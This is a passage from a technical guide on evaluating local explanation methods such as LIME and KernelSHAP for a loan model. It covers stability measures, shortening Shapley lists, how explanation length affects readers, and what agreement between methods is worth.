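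Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, is the largest ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ over all x′ within distance r of x. It stays finite as long as the attributions do, whereas the Lipschitz ratio can be infinite. For either measure, the report should state how many inputs the tester tried, because the tester can't try them all, and trying more can raise the maximum found but never lower it.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, measure stability with percentage changes so that they can compare methods with different scales. Relative input stability is the percentage change in the explanation divided by the percentage change in the input. Relative output stability divides by the change in the model's output instead, and a third version divides by the change in the network's internal values, which an outsider can't see. All three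 take the worst case among variations of the input that keep the same prediction, as *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) explains. Percentages are unreliable for small attributions, since a change from 0.001 to 0.003 is a 200% increase but too small to notice on a bar chart.

### Did the model's behaviour change too?

A correct explanation has to change when the model's behavior changes. Suppose f(x) = x below zero and 5x above it. The slope is 1 at x = −0.01 and 5 at x = 0.01, so an accurate explanation changes by 4 between two almost identical inputs, which gives a Lipschitz ratio of 4 / 0.02 = 200. A method that always reports a slope of 1 gets a perfect score of 0, even though it is wrong for every input above zero.

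Dividing by the change in output doesn't solve this. The output rises from −0.01 to 0.05, so the ratio for the accurate slopes is 4 / 0.06, or about 67, while the useless method still gets 0.

Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, suggest a better comparison. At each of the two inputs, they draw a straight line through f's output with the slope that the explanation gives. They then take the difference between the two lines halfway between the inputs and divide it by the distance. Here the accurate lines both give 0 at the halfway point, which is 0, so the score is a perfect 0. With a slope of 1 at both inputs, the lines give 0 and 0.04, and the score is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2.

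They tried both measures on 50 photographs. A method that returns the same map for every picture got a perfect 0 on the Lipschitz measure. The network's own gradients scored 0.64 under random changes to the picture and 10.5 under changes designed to lower the network's score. On the new measure, the gradients scored 0.00 and 0.39, while the constant map scored 3.70 and 3.18.

The new measure isn't perfect either. For inputs −0.01 and 0.03, it gives a score of 1 although both slopes are right, because the accurate lines give 0.01 and 0.05 at the halfway point, 0.01. The measure also treats attributions as slopes, so it doesn't suit Shapley values. With a reference value of −1, the Shapley value of x rises only from 0.99 to 1.05 between −0.01 and 0.01, while the slope changes fivefold. A Shapley value changes suddenly where f's output does, for example at a split in a decision tree.

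Sometimes the explainer clearly causes the instability. In the earlier example of f(x) = x³ − x with LIME's default bins, the coefficient was +0.34 just below zero and −0.34 just above it. On both sides, f has a slope of almost exactly −1 and its output hardly changes, so the reversal comes entirely from the bin edge.

The tester can distinguish these cases by querying f around both inputs. If a small increase in the feature has the same effect at x and x′ but the attributions differ by more than the noise, the method is unstable. If the effects differ, the explanations should differ too, and the officer should be told where the change occurs. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove that a locally smooth f guarantees some stability for SHAP and some other methods, so a sudden change in SHAP's attributions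 is a good reason to check f for a sudden change.

Averaging explanations over nearby inputs makes them more stable. In the example with slopes of 1 and 5, averaging the slope over a distance of 0.1 on each side gives 2.8 at −0.01 and 3.2 at 0.01, a change of 0.4 instead of 4. Both averages are reasonable summaries of the whole range but wrong for a very small change in the input. Sarpong and Commey report that this smoothing lowers max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, doesn't worsen infidelity. They conclude that stability and faithfulness aren't strictly opposed, and that the conflict is between describing f at x and describing its average behaviour nearby.

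### Binning age without retraining the model

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel compared run-to-run noise with the effect of changing the input. He trained a forest of 200 trees on the Adult census data to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. Without retraining it, he replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin, using three, five or ten bins that either had equal widths or held equal numbers of people. Each time, he explained the forest's predictions for the same 120 people.

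KernelSHAP used 40 background rows and 1,500 subsets of the 12 features, with three repeats. LIME used 5,000 samples and five repeats, with its own binning switched off. Patel measured the noise by rerunning each method on the original ages with different seeds. The table gives the median change in the attribution for age. KernelSHAP's figures are in units of probability and LIME's are slopes, so only their ratios to the noise can be compared across the two methods.

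| Age bins | KernelSHAP, change | Ratio to its noise | LIME, change | Ratio to its noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |
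| None (noise alone) | 0.00036 | 1 | 0.00226 | 1 |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its noise in all six conditions, but LIME's did in only two. Without the last row, a reader would probably have attributed all twelve changes to binning.

The rankings hardly changed. The median top-3 overlap was 1.00 in every condition, and the median rank correlation was at least 0.979. With 12 features, a correlation of 0.979 can mean that one feature moved two places. Two LIME runs on the original ages agreed less, with a median rank correlation of 0.944. An officer who needs a shortlist could therefore ignore the binning, but one who quotes the size of an attribution might not be able to.

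Checks on accuracy and fit would have missed the changes in the explanations. The forest's AUC stayed between 0.910 and 0.914, and its predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94% of people, the predicted class stayed the same but KernelSHAP's attribution changed by more than it did in 95% of reruns. LIME's median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545, even with three equal-width bins, where its coefficient changed by about three times the noise.

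Comparing a change with the noise doesn't show whether the change matters. KernelSHAP's smallest change was 2.4 times its noise but less than a tenth of a percentage point. LIME's changes exceeded its noise in two of six conditions, but that count depends on the number of samples. With 16 times as many samples, LIME's noise should fall to about 0.0006, and if the changes stayed the same, they would exceed it in four conditions.

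The seeds also complicate the comparison. Patel used the same seeds for the original and binned ages, which cancels much of the noise in the measured change, but estimated the noise itself by comparing different seeds. A ratio below 1 therefore means that the effect is smaller than the variation between runs, though there may still be an effect.

The main limitation of the design is that binning changes the input itself as well as how it is represented. Patel shows that, for KernelSHAP, binning is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model for a person of a different age, against background rows with different ages. With three bins of equal width, everyone under about 41 becomes 29, so a 17-year-old is treated as 12 years older. KernelSHAP's attributions may be right to change in response. LIME fits a straight line to what is now a step function, which may smooth out a real effect.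 Its slope can also stay the same when the score changes, because the surrogate's constant can change instead, whereas KernelSHAP's attributions must add up to the new score.

The study covers one feature, one dataset and one forest, so the ratios may not apply elsewhere. It also doesn't test whether the explanations are correct. Any tester can copy the method in the last row of the table, which needs only a few extra runs.

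### When the black box is noisy or new

So far, f has always returned the same output for the same input. A language model on somebody else's server may return different outputs, and fixing LIME's seed doesn't prevent that. The tester should therefore submit the unchanged application 20 times before explaining it.

Suppose the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. KernelSHAP needs only eight scores for the three loan features and has no sampling noise, but its attribution for the missing job would still have a standard error of 0.037. Querying each of the eight inputs ten times and averaging the scores would reduce this to 0.012. If the model returns only "refuse" or "accept", the tester can use the share of refusals as the score, but with 20 queries its standard error can be as high as 0.11. Submitting the original application again at the end also helps show whether the owner changed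 the model during the test.

Retraining is different, because it produces a new f. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared explanations of chest X-rays before and after further training of three networks. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times, and measured how far the highlighted regions overlapped (1 means completely):

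| Explanation method | DenseNet201 | InceptionV3 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.699 | 0.777 | 0.519 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.690 | 0.643 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with one explanation method and DenseNet201 with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone making a claim about stability has to name the method. Low overlap isn't necessarily a fault, though, because the extra training improved all three networks and may have changed what they rely on.

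Two models can also make the same decisions for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared 93,510 pairs of explanations from models with matching predictions across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs, the two sets of SHAP values had a rank correlation below 0.5. Agreement was much higher between models of the same type than between, say, a tree-based model and a linear one. In one example, both models rated a defendant as high-risk, but one relied most on prior convictions and the other on age.

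"Matching predictions" here means the same yes-or-no decision, so one model could score an applicant at 0.51 and the other at 0.97. Some of the disagreement between their explanations may come from these score differences. The only information LIME and KernelSHAP use about a model is its outputs on the samples, so two models that give every sample the same score get identical explanations if the seed is the same. After the lender retrains its model, the tester can run the saved samples through the new version and see which scores changed. If the changes are mostly for unrealistic applicants, the new explanation may differ even though the model treats real applicants as it did before.

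## Is the explanation short enough, and what does shortening lose?

The loan explanation has used only three features until now, so the officer could see all of them. A real credit model may use dozens, and somebody has to decide how many to show. A shorter list is easier to read, but it may fail tests that the full list passed.

### What to count

The length of a linear explanation is K, the number of features it uses, but people count features differently. Koriche and colleagues include the surrogate's constant in the count. They also count yes-or-no columns instead of the original attributes, and they turned 11 attributes of the Adult data into 42 columns, up to four per attribute. Five coefficients could therefore describe five attributes, or only age if they were the constant and four age bins.

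The length of a rule-based explanation depends on how many rules apply and how many conditions each rule has. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network whose predictions are weighted sums of learned rules. The rules have 2.4 conditions on average, but on one dataset an average decision involves 19 rules. If those rules are of typical length, a reader has to read about 45 conditions.

The tester counts words for text and regions for images. Region counts are hard to compare because five cells of a 4 × 4 grid cover 31% of an image, while five cells of a 30 × 10 grid cover less than 2%. The tester should therefore also report the share of the image that the regions cover.

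### Cutting a list of Shapley values

LIME users choose K, the number of features in the explanation, before the fit. SHAP gives every feature a value, so users who want a short list have to shorten the full one themselves, as Amparore and colleagues point out.

Suppose the average score is 0.30 and another applicant scores 0.70, above the lender's cutoff of 0.5. Six features have Shapley values of +0.25, −0.20, +0.12, +0.10, +0.08 and +0.05, which add up to the difference of 0.40. A dashboard that keeps the K largest values, regardless of sign, would show this:

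| K | Average plus the features shown | Implied decision | Omitted upward | Omitted downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | Refusal | +0.35 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | Loan | +0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.47 | Loan | +0.23 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.57 | Refusal | +0.13 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.65 | Refusal | +0.05 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.70 | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

If the explanation lists only the top two or three features, each Shapley value shown is still correct, but the values no longer add up to f(x). A loan officer who adds them up would conclude that the applicant should have got the loan.

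Adding a feature to the list can widen the gap at the instance. The gap is 0.15 with one feature and 0.35 with two, because the contributions omitted from the one-feature list have opposite signs and partly cancel. Omitted contributions can also cancel completely. The features worth +0.25, +0.10 and +0.05 add up to 0.40, so a list of those three has no gap, even though it omits the second- and third-largest contributions.

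The tester should therefore keep the features in order of size and add a line for the remainder, with upward and downward contributions separate. With K = 4, that line would be "two other features: +0.13", and the display would add up to 0.70 again. The officer can see that the list is incomplete because the remainder of 0.13 is larger than two of the four contributions above it. With K = 5, the remainder is a single feature, so the last line might as well name it.

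### What LIME's refit hides

Because LIME refits its coefficients, dropping age from the loan explanation left a gap of only 0.042. But the refit doesn't recover the information about age. The coefficients for the job and the amount stay at 0.33 and 0.28, while the constant rises from 0.104 to 0.248. Most of age's 0.18 is now in the constant, which an officer would probably read as a starting level unrelated to this applicant.

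If the omitted feature is correlated with one that remains, refitting the surrogate adds part of the omitted feature's effect to the remaining feature's coefficient. For f = x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.95, dropping x₂ raises the coefficient of x₁ from 1 to 1.95. The surrogate still predicts well on realistic samples, but 1.95 is nearly twice the effect of changing x₁ alone.

### Choosing K

To choose K for LIME, the tester refits the surrogate at every length and plots the local fit and the gap at the instance. Like the width sweep, this needs no new queries. These are the results for the applicant with three features:

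| K | Features | Constant | R² | Gap at the instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.736 | 0 | 0.164 |
| 1 | Job | 0.472 | 0.49 | 0.098 |
| 2 | Job, amount | 0.248 | 0.85 | 0.042 |
| 3 | Job, amount, age | 0.104 | 0.995 | 0.006 |

If an explanation must have an R² of at least 0.8 and a gap of at most 0.05 to pass, the shortest one that passes has two features. For a list of Shapley values, the tester plots the gap and the omitted contributions at each length K. With a gap limit of 0.15, the six-feature list passes at K = 1, fails at 2 and 3, and passes again from 4. It passes at K = 1 because the omitted positive and negative contributions largely cancel, so the tester should choose K = 4, the shortest length from which every longer list also passes.

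The tester should then repeat the stability test at that length. If the last feature shown keeps swapping places with the first one omitted, changing K by one may help.

A shortened rule needs a new precision test, because dropping a condition makes the rule apply to more people. Among the eight loan applicants, equally weighted, the rule "no job and an amount over 5,000" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%. Dropping the amount condition leaves the earlier rule, "no job", which has a precision of 75% and a coverage of 50%.

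Adding features doesn't always help. Amparore and colleagues tried three values of K with six types of model on drug-use data. As K rose, SHAP's gap shrank for all six, but LIME's stayed large for three of them even at the highest K. Local fit hardly changed for either method. Koriche and colleagues varied the number of coefficients from one to eight on four datasets. The relevance error of their methods fell steadily. LIME's error didn't fall steadily on the COMPAS data, and at eight coefficients it was about four times that of their exact method.

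Comparing the short surrogate with one that can use every feature shows how much of the error comes from the length limit. Koriche and colleagues fitted both kinds. On the Credit Approval dataset, removing the limit of five coefficients reduced the fit error only from 0.107 to 0.090, so most of the error probably comes from using a linear surrogate at all. On Nomao, the error fell from 0.224 to 0.124, which suggests that the limit caused nearly half of it.

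### Columns that belong together

In the six-feature example, suppose the contributions of +0.12, +0.10 and +0.08 come from three yes-or-no columns for occupation. A list of the top two columns would leave occupation out. If the three columns are combined into a single feature, occupation contributes +0.30 and ranks first. The applicant then has four reasons instead of six, and the top three give 0.65, which previously took five columns.

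Adding up the columns' Shapley values is a quick way to get the group's total. The sum can be wrong if three or more features interact, so switching the columns together and recalculating is safer.

Correlated columns can also make an explanation that is too short look adequate. Suppose f is the average of income and credit limit, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.95. A surrogate that uses only income has an R² of 0.975 on realistic samples, so an explanation with K = 1 would pass almost any test of local fit. Yet half of f's response comes from the credit limit, as changing the credit limit alone would show.

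Grouping can also go too far. "Financial circumstances: +0.55" is one line, but the applicant learns very little from it if it covers twenty columns, some of which lowered the score. A group should have a name the reader already understands, and the tester should keep its members' individual values available.

### How length affects people

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan and colleagues tested 100 people. Longer explanations slowed them down and left them less satisfied, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025).

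Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran a larger version. They recruited 900 people online and asked them about meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a set of rules, with 2, 5 or 10 lines in the two experiments on length. People had to predict the system's recommendation, check whether a given recommendation was right, or work out whether changing one input would change that answer.

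Each extra line added about a second to the response time, so going from 2 lines to 10 added eight or nine seconds. The paper's text and table differ on whether the slowdown was statistically significant for meals or for medicines. The number of lines had no significant effect on accuracy in either setting. Defining a new concept added about six seconds, which is a reason not to invent names for groups of columns. The type of question mattered more than length. Questions about a changed input took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, and the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high.

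Only 128 of the 300 people recruited for the experiments on length passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis, so the results may not hold for people who find such explanations difficult. A ten-line set of rules is easier to use than a list of ten contributions, because the reader only has to find the line that applies instead of combining all ten contributions to reconstruct the score.

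*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) came closer to that task. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and people saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and predictions.

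In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw two coefficients were the best at guessing what the model would predict, and those who saw eight did worse than those who saw none. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but the second experiment, with 750 new people, gave the same result.

Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. On typical apartments, people who saw two coefficients followed the model no more closely than people who saw none and knew only that it used eight features. One unusual apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who saw none. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated this difference. A lender could similarly flag an unusual application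 beside its explanation, instead of expecting the officer to notice.

These results don't show that cutting an eight-feature explanation to two features would help. The short explanation was complete because the model used only two features, whereas someone who sees only two of eight contributions has to guess the other six.

More recent studies haven't filled this gap. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared highlighting, a bar chart, a longer text and no explanation, but the formats differed in more than length, and people often spent very little time on the explanations. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested increasingly detailed explanations in a system for breast cancer care and favoured concise, relevant ones for reducing mental load. *CoAX* (2026) made the right kind of comparison by varying the number of attributes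 from one to nine, but it simulated its participants with a model of human reasoning.

A lender can run its own test by giving some officers a short list and others a long one. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two suitable tasks: predicting the model's output for a given case, and changing one attribute to get a different output. If 70% of answers were correct with one list and 80% with the other, the lender would need about 290 independent answers per list to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Baer and colleagues point out, however, that people can predict a model's output correctly by learning an association without understanding the model's rule.

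### Seven items

People often justify a limit of seven features by citing the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that we can hold about seven items in working memory. Koriche and colleagues cite him too, along with later research that puts the limit at four or five when the items interact.

Miller's items are chunks, however, and a chunk can be complex. Lage and colleagues give the example of nine letters that become three items once the reader recognises CIA, FBI and NSA. An experienced loan officer may treat income, debt and savings as one chunk, while an applicant may need several chunks to understand "debt-to-income ratio". The explanation also stays on the screen, so nobody has to memorise it.

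The experiments don't support a limit of seven in particular. Ten lines of rules didn't reduce accuracy, while a model with eight coefficients was harder to predict than one with two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested nothing between two and eight, so their results fit a limit of three as well as seven. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) still leaves a counterpart to Miller's rule for tabular data to future research. Until one is established, seven is a reasonable length to try first, but it doesn't justify cutting an eighth feature that the explanation needs to pass.

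### When no short explanation passes

Some predictions have no short explanation. Suppose 20 features each add 0.02 to an average of 0.30, giving a score of 0.70. Any five of them raise the score only to 0.40, and which five rank highest depends on tiny differences or on the random seed.

The tester should first group columns that belong together, then try a small decision tree in case the linear form is the problem. If neither works, the officer can show the largest contributions with the remainder and offer the full list on request. For the 20 equal features, it would be more accurate to report that many small differences raised the score and that none added more than 0.02.

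A United States lender must give a refused applicant its principal reasons, even if no short list reproduces the score. In the six-feature example, the lender could list the four features that contributed +0.25, +0.12, +0.10 and +0.08, and leave out the one that contributed −0.20, which counted in the applicant's favour. Those four alone would bring the score to 0.85 instead of 0.70, so the lender can present them as the main reasons for the refusal but not as a full account of the score.

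## Does a second explanation method agree?

A loan officer who doubts LIME's explanation can check whether KernelSHAP gives the same reasons. This is common practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 22 of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction. But two methods can agree by chance or because they share a fault, and they can disagree when both are right.

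For the 22-year-old applicant, LIME and KernelSHAP rank the three features in the same order. Their agreement is weak evidence for the ranking, because two random orders would match one time in six and both methods used the same eight scores.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

The data scientists mostly judged agreement by whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. All but one thought the sizes of attributions from different methods weren't directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The table shows the average score for two lists with random orders and signs, where M is the number of features and k is the length of the lists.

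| Measure | Chance level | M = 10, k = 5 | M = 30, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | k / M | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Sign agreement: shared features with the same sign | k / 2M | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Rank agreement: shared features in the same position | 1 / M | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Signed rank agreement: same position and same sign | 1 / 2M | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Rank correlation over all features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
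| Share of feature pairs in the same order | ½ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Individual results vary around these averages. With 10 features, two random top-5 lists share at least four features 10% of the time. With 30 features, they share at least three 2% of the time. The standard deviation of a random rank correlation is 1/√(M − 1), or 0.33 for 10 features, so a correlation of 0.3 between two methods is weak evidence that they agree. Random signs match more than half the time if most attributions in both lists have the same sign. If 80% are positive in each list, they match 68% of the time.

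Rank agreement is strict because it counts only features that have the same rank in both explanations. If one method ranks the features A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them F, A, B, C, D, the top-5 overlap is 80% but the rank agreement is zero, because F pushes the others down one place. The tester should therefore report the overlap as well.

Two explanation methods can easily agree more than random lists would. If the lender's model relies on income for everybody, any two reasonable methods will usually put income near the top. A better baseline is the overlap between LIME's list for this applicant and KernelSHAP's lists for other applicants. If the overlap is 80% for the same applicant and 78% for different ones, the agreement confirms what the model uses in general but gives almost no evidence about why it refused this applicant.

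### When both methods are right

Suppose that f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) and the instance is (1, 1). The sum is 2, well above the ceiling of 1, so small changes to either feature leave the output at 1. A surrogate fitted in a small neighbourhood gives slopes of 0 and 0. For Shapley values with a reference of (0, 0), we need four outputs:

- v(nothing) = 0
- v(x₁) = 1
- v(x₂) = 1
- v(both) = 1

Whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½(1) + ½(0) = 0.5. LIME would show that neither feature matters, while KernelSHAP would show that they matter equally and together account for the whole change in the output. Both are correct, because LIME's result applies to small changes in the features and KernelSHAP's applies to the whole distance from the reference.

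Even for a linear model, two exact methods can rank the features in opposite orders. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the black-box model f but use different inputs and different measures of error. Some match f's outputs, and others match its slopes (gradients), which usually requires access to the model's internals. The table applies this result to f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the instance (1, 5), with a reference of (0, 0).

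| Method | Inputs it uses | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The instance alone | 3 and 1 |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | The instance with random noise added | 3 and 1 |
| Gradient × Input | The instance, with each slope multiplied by the feature's value | 3 and 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | Points on the line from the reference to the instance | 3 and 5 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Copies of the instance with some features set to zero | 3 and 5 |

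The first two rows contain slopes, and the others contain each feature's share of the output. LIME is in the second group because Han and colleagues use its yes-or-no version. LIME gives slopes, like C-LIME, when it runs on raw numbers with binning turned off.

They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error reaches at least d. This is because the explanation is itself a linear model, so its error on its worst input is at least d, and any neighbourhood containing that input will do.

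For min(1, x₁ + x₂), with both features between 0 and 1, the best linear model is 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and d is 0.25. The local explanation, which always predicts 1, is exact near (1, 1) but off by 1 at (0, 0). The Shapley explanation, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, is exact at both of those points but off by 0.5 at (1, 0).

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The bad neighbourhood may be far from any applicant the lender will see, and if f is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. An experiment in the same paper is more useful to a tester. Han and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy for 100 records, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method is good, altering those features should change the prediction little. When they set the features to zero, the five methods that give shares did best. When they added random noise,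 the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The best method therefore depended on the test, much as Yeh and colleagues proved for infidelity.

Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that returns the model itself when the model is linear. For continuous features, this criterion favours slopes because it treats the coefficients, 3 and 1, as the correct answer. But a lender who has to say how much of this applicant's score came from each feature needs the contributions, 3 and 5.

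### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their tabular data were records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each (the COMPAS data), and 1,000 German loan applicants, with twenty each. They also explained a network that sorts news stories by topic and another that recognises objects in photographs. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the COMPAS features, so sampling noise explains little of what they found.

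On the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German data, and it was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression. One suggested reason is that complicated models are harder to approximate, which would make different methods go wrong in different ways.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from comparing slopes (how fast the output changes with each feature) with shares (how much each feature contributes to the output). The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues' analysis predicts this pattern even if every method works perfectly.

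Some of the results also look different when compared with chance. For the COMPAS network, the comparison used the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the overlap is always at least 60%, and random lists average 71%. On the news stories, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but random rankings would score only about 0.02 because the stories averaged about 44 words.

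LIME and KernelSHAP agreed best on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a top-k overlap of 95%. They hid the same regions, which followed the outlines of objects. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. A tester who compared only one pair could conclude that explanations of photographs are reliable or that they are worthless, depending on the pair.

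The researchers also showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When people saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP work better on tabular data, none of which involves checking what f does.

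In the paper's best-known result, 86% of responses showed people either resolving disagreements by arbitrary rules or not knowing how to resolve them. This figure comes from the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two used other measures, such as faithfulness. These responses are enough to show that the problem exists, but not how common it is in the profession.

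### When agreement is worth something

Agreement between two explanation methods is evidence only to the extent that they would make different mistakes. Suppose there are ten features and each method correctly identifies the main one 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine features, both are right 49% of the time and both make the same mistake 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 70% of the time.

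LIME and KernelSHAP share a likely source of error because both query the model on artificial inputs. The earlier example used a 67-year-old retiree's values as substitutes. Changing f's score for one impossible applicant, a 22-year-old pensioner, made both methods rank the amount as most important instead of the missing job, even though f's scores for all possible applicants stayed the same.

A dishonest lender could produce this kind of agreement on purpose. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP use, so neither explanation reveals the discrimination. Developers can also raise agreement without intending to deceive. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, and lets the developer control how much the methods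 disagree. Agreement on such a model comes partly from its training, so it is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful.

An explanation can also reflect the biases of the method that produced it. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines whether attribution methods for text favour certain words or positions. The methods gave different attributions for the same trained model, so at least some of the bias came from the methods rather than the model. Two methods with the same bias would agree on words that the model hardly uses.

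*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) makes the best recent case for using agreement between methods. The researchers' tool displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side, along with rules extracted from the same random forest. On the German loan data, all three attribution methods linked savings of less than 100 marks, long loans and large loans to bad credit, and the rules generally supported this. The researchers argue that a pattern found by several techniques is less likely to be a quirk of one of them, but that agreement doesn't show that the model is correct or fair, or that the pattern is causal.

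Their results show why the choice of methods matters. For applicants with other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agreed, but the rules implied the opposite. A tester who had run only LIME and KernelSHAP would have seen no disagreement. The rules may be wrong, though, because the tool counts how many rules mention a range of values, and a rule from deep inside a tree counts as much as one that affects most applicants.

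In the same study, TreeSHAP and LIME showed a clear effect for applicants with no checking account, while KernelSHAP was close to neutral. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, so with the same settings and enough samples they should match. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues attribute such differences to the methods' different assumptions, but the cause may be simpler. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* points out that KernelSHAP's software by default selects features before it fits the regression and can set the attributions of the rest to exactly zero. Different background rows could also be the cause.

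The evidence from XALIGN has limits as well. The researchers judged agreement by eye, and the display averages attributions over all test applicants in the same range. If one method gives two applicants attributions of +0.2 and −0.2 and another gives them −0.2 and +0.2, both averages are zero, so the methods look identical although they disagree about both applicants. Three experts tried the tool and thought it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but the study had no comparison group.

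*AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper on detecting poultry disease from sound, warns that explanation methods may agree on constant background noise. If the model does rely on that noise, the explanations describe it correctly, but the model is using sound that doesn't indicate disease. The paper also argues that similarity scores don't test whether agreement exceeds chance.

### Choosing the second method

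The second method should therefore share as little as possible with the first, apart from f itself. The table is for a tester who has already run KernelSHAP.

| Second method | What it shares with KernelSHAP | What agreement helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with yes-or-no features | Artificial inputs, and possibly the same reference values | A result that depends on KernelSHAP's weights |
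| Exact TreeSHAP with the same background | The definition of the attributions, including the artificial inputs | Sampling error |
| Gradients | Only f | An effect that exists only for large changes |
| Counterfactual search | Altered inputs, but no surrogate or attributions | A ranking unrelated to the decision |
| Direct query | Only f and the values that the tester chooses | A wrong prediction about that particular change |

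LIME is the usual second method but adds the least evidence. Still, a difference between it and KernelSHAP can show that features interact. If both methods use the same yes-or-no samples and the features act separately, ordinary weighted regression gives the same coefficients whatever the weights. For the loan applicant, LIME's coefficients are each 0.03 higher than KernelSHAP's because the features reinforce one another.

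A tester with access to the trees can use TreeSHAP to show that KernelSHAP used too few samples. This comparison won't reveal unsuitable reference values, because both methods would use the same ones.

Gradients avoid artificial combinations of features, but they need a smooth model, so Krishna and colleagues didn't use them on forests. A gradient also describes the model at only a single point. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model f could be any polynomial, its output and gradient at x reveal nothing about its decisions elsewhere. A limit on how fast the slope can change makes the gradient useful. If the slope is 2 and changes by at most 4 per unit, a step of size λ raises the output by at least 2λ − 2λ², so any step smaller than 1 must raise it. Someone outside the company rarely knows such a limit.

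A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. For the loan applicant, replacing any two of the three features reverses the refusal, but replacing only one doesn't. The search therefore returns three equally short answers, and each feature appears in two of them. This tie is compatible with the ranking of job, amount and age, because the ranking explains the score rather than the decision.

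A direct query is the best second method when the officer's claim is about a particular change. If the explanation implies that a smaller loan would lower the score, the tester can resubmit the application with a smaller loan and see whether the score falls. A query can't confirm an attribution of 0.30 by itself, because it doesn't divide credit among features.

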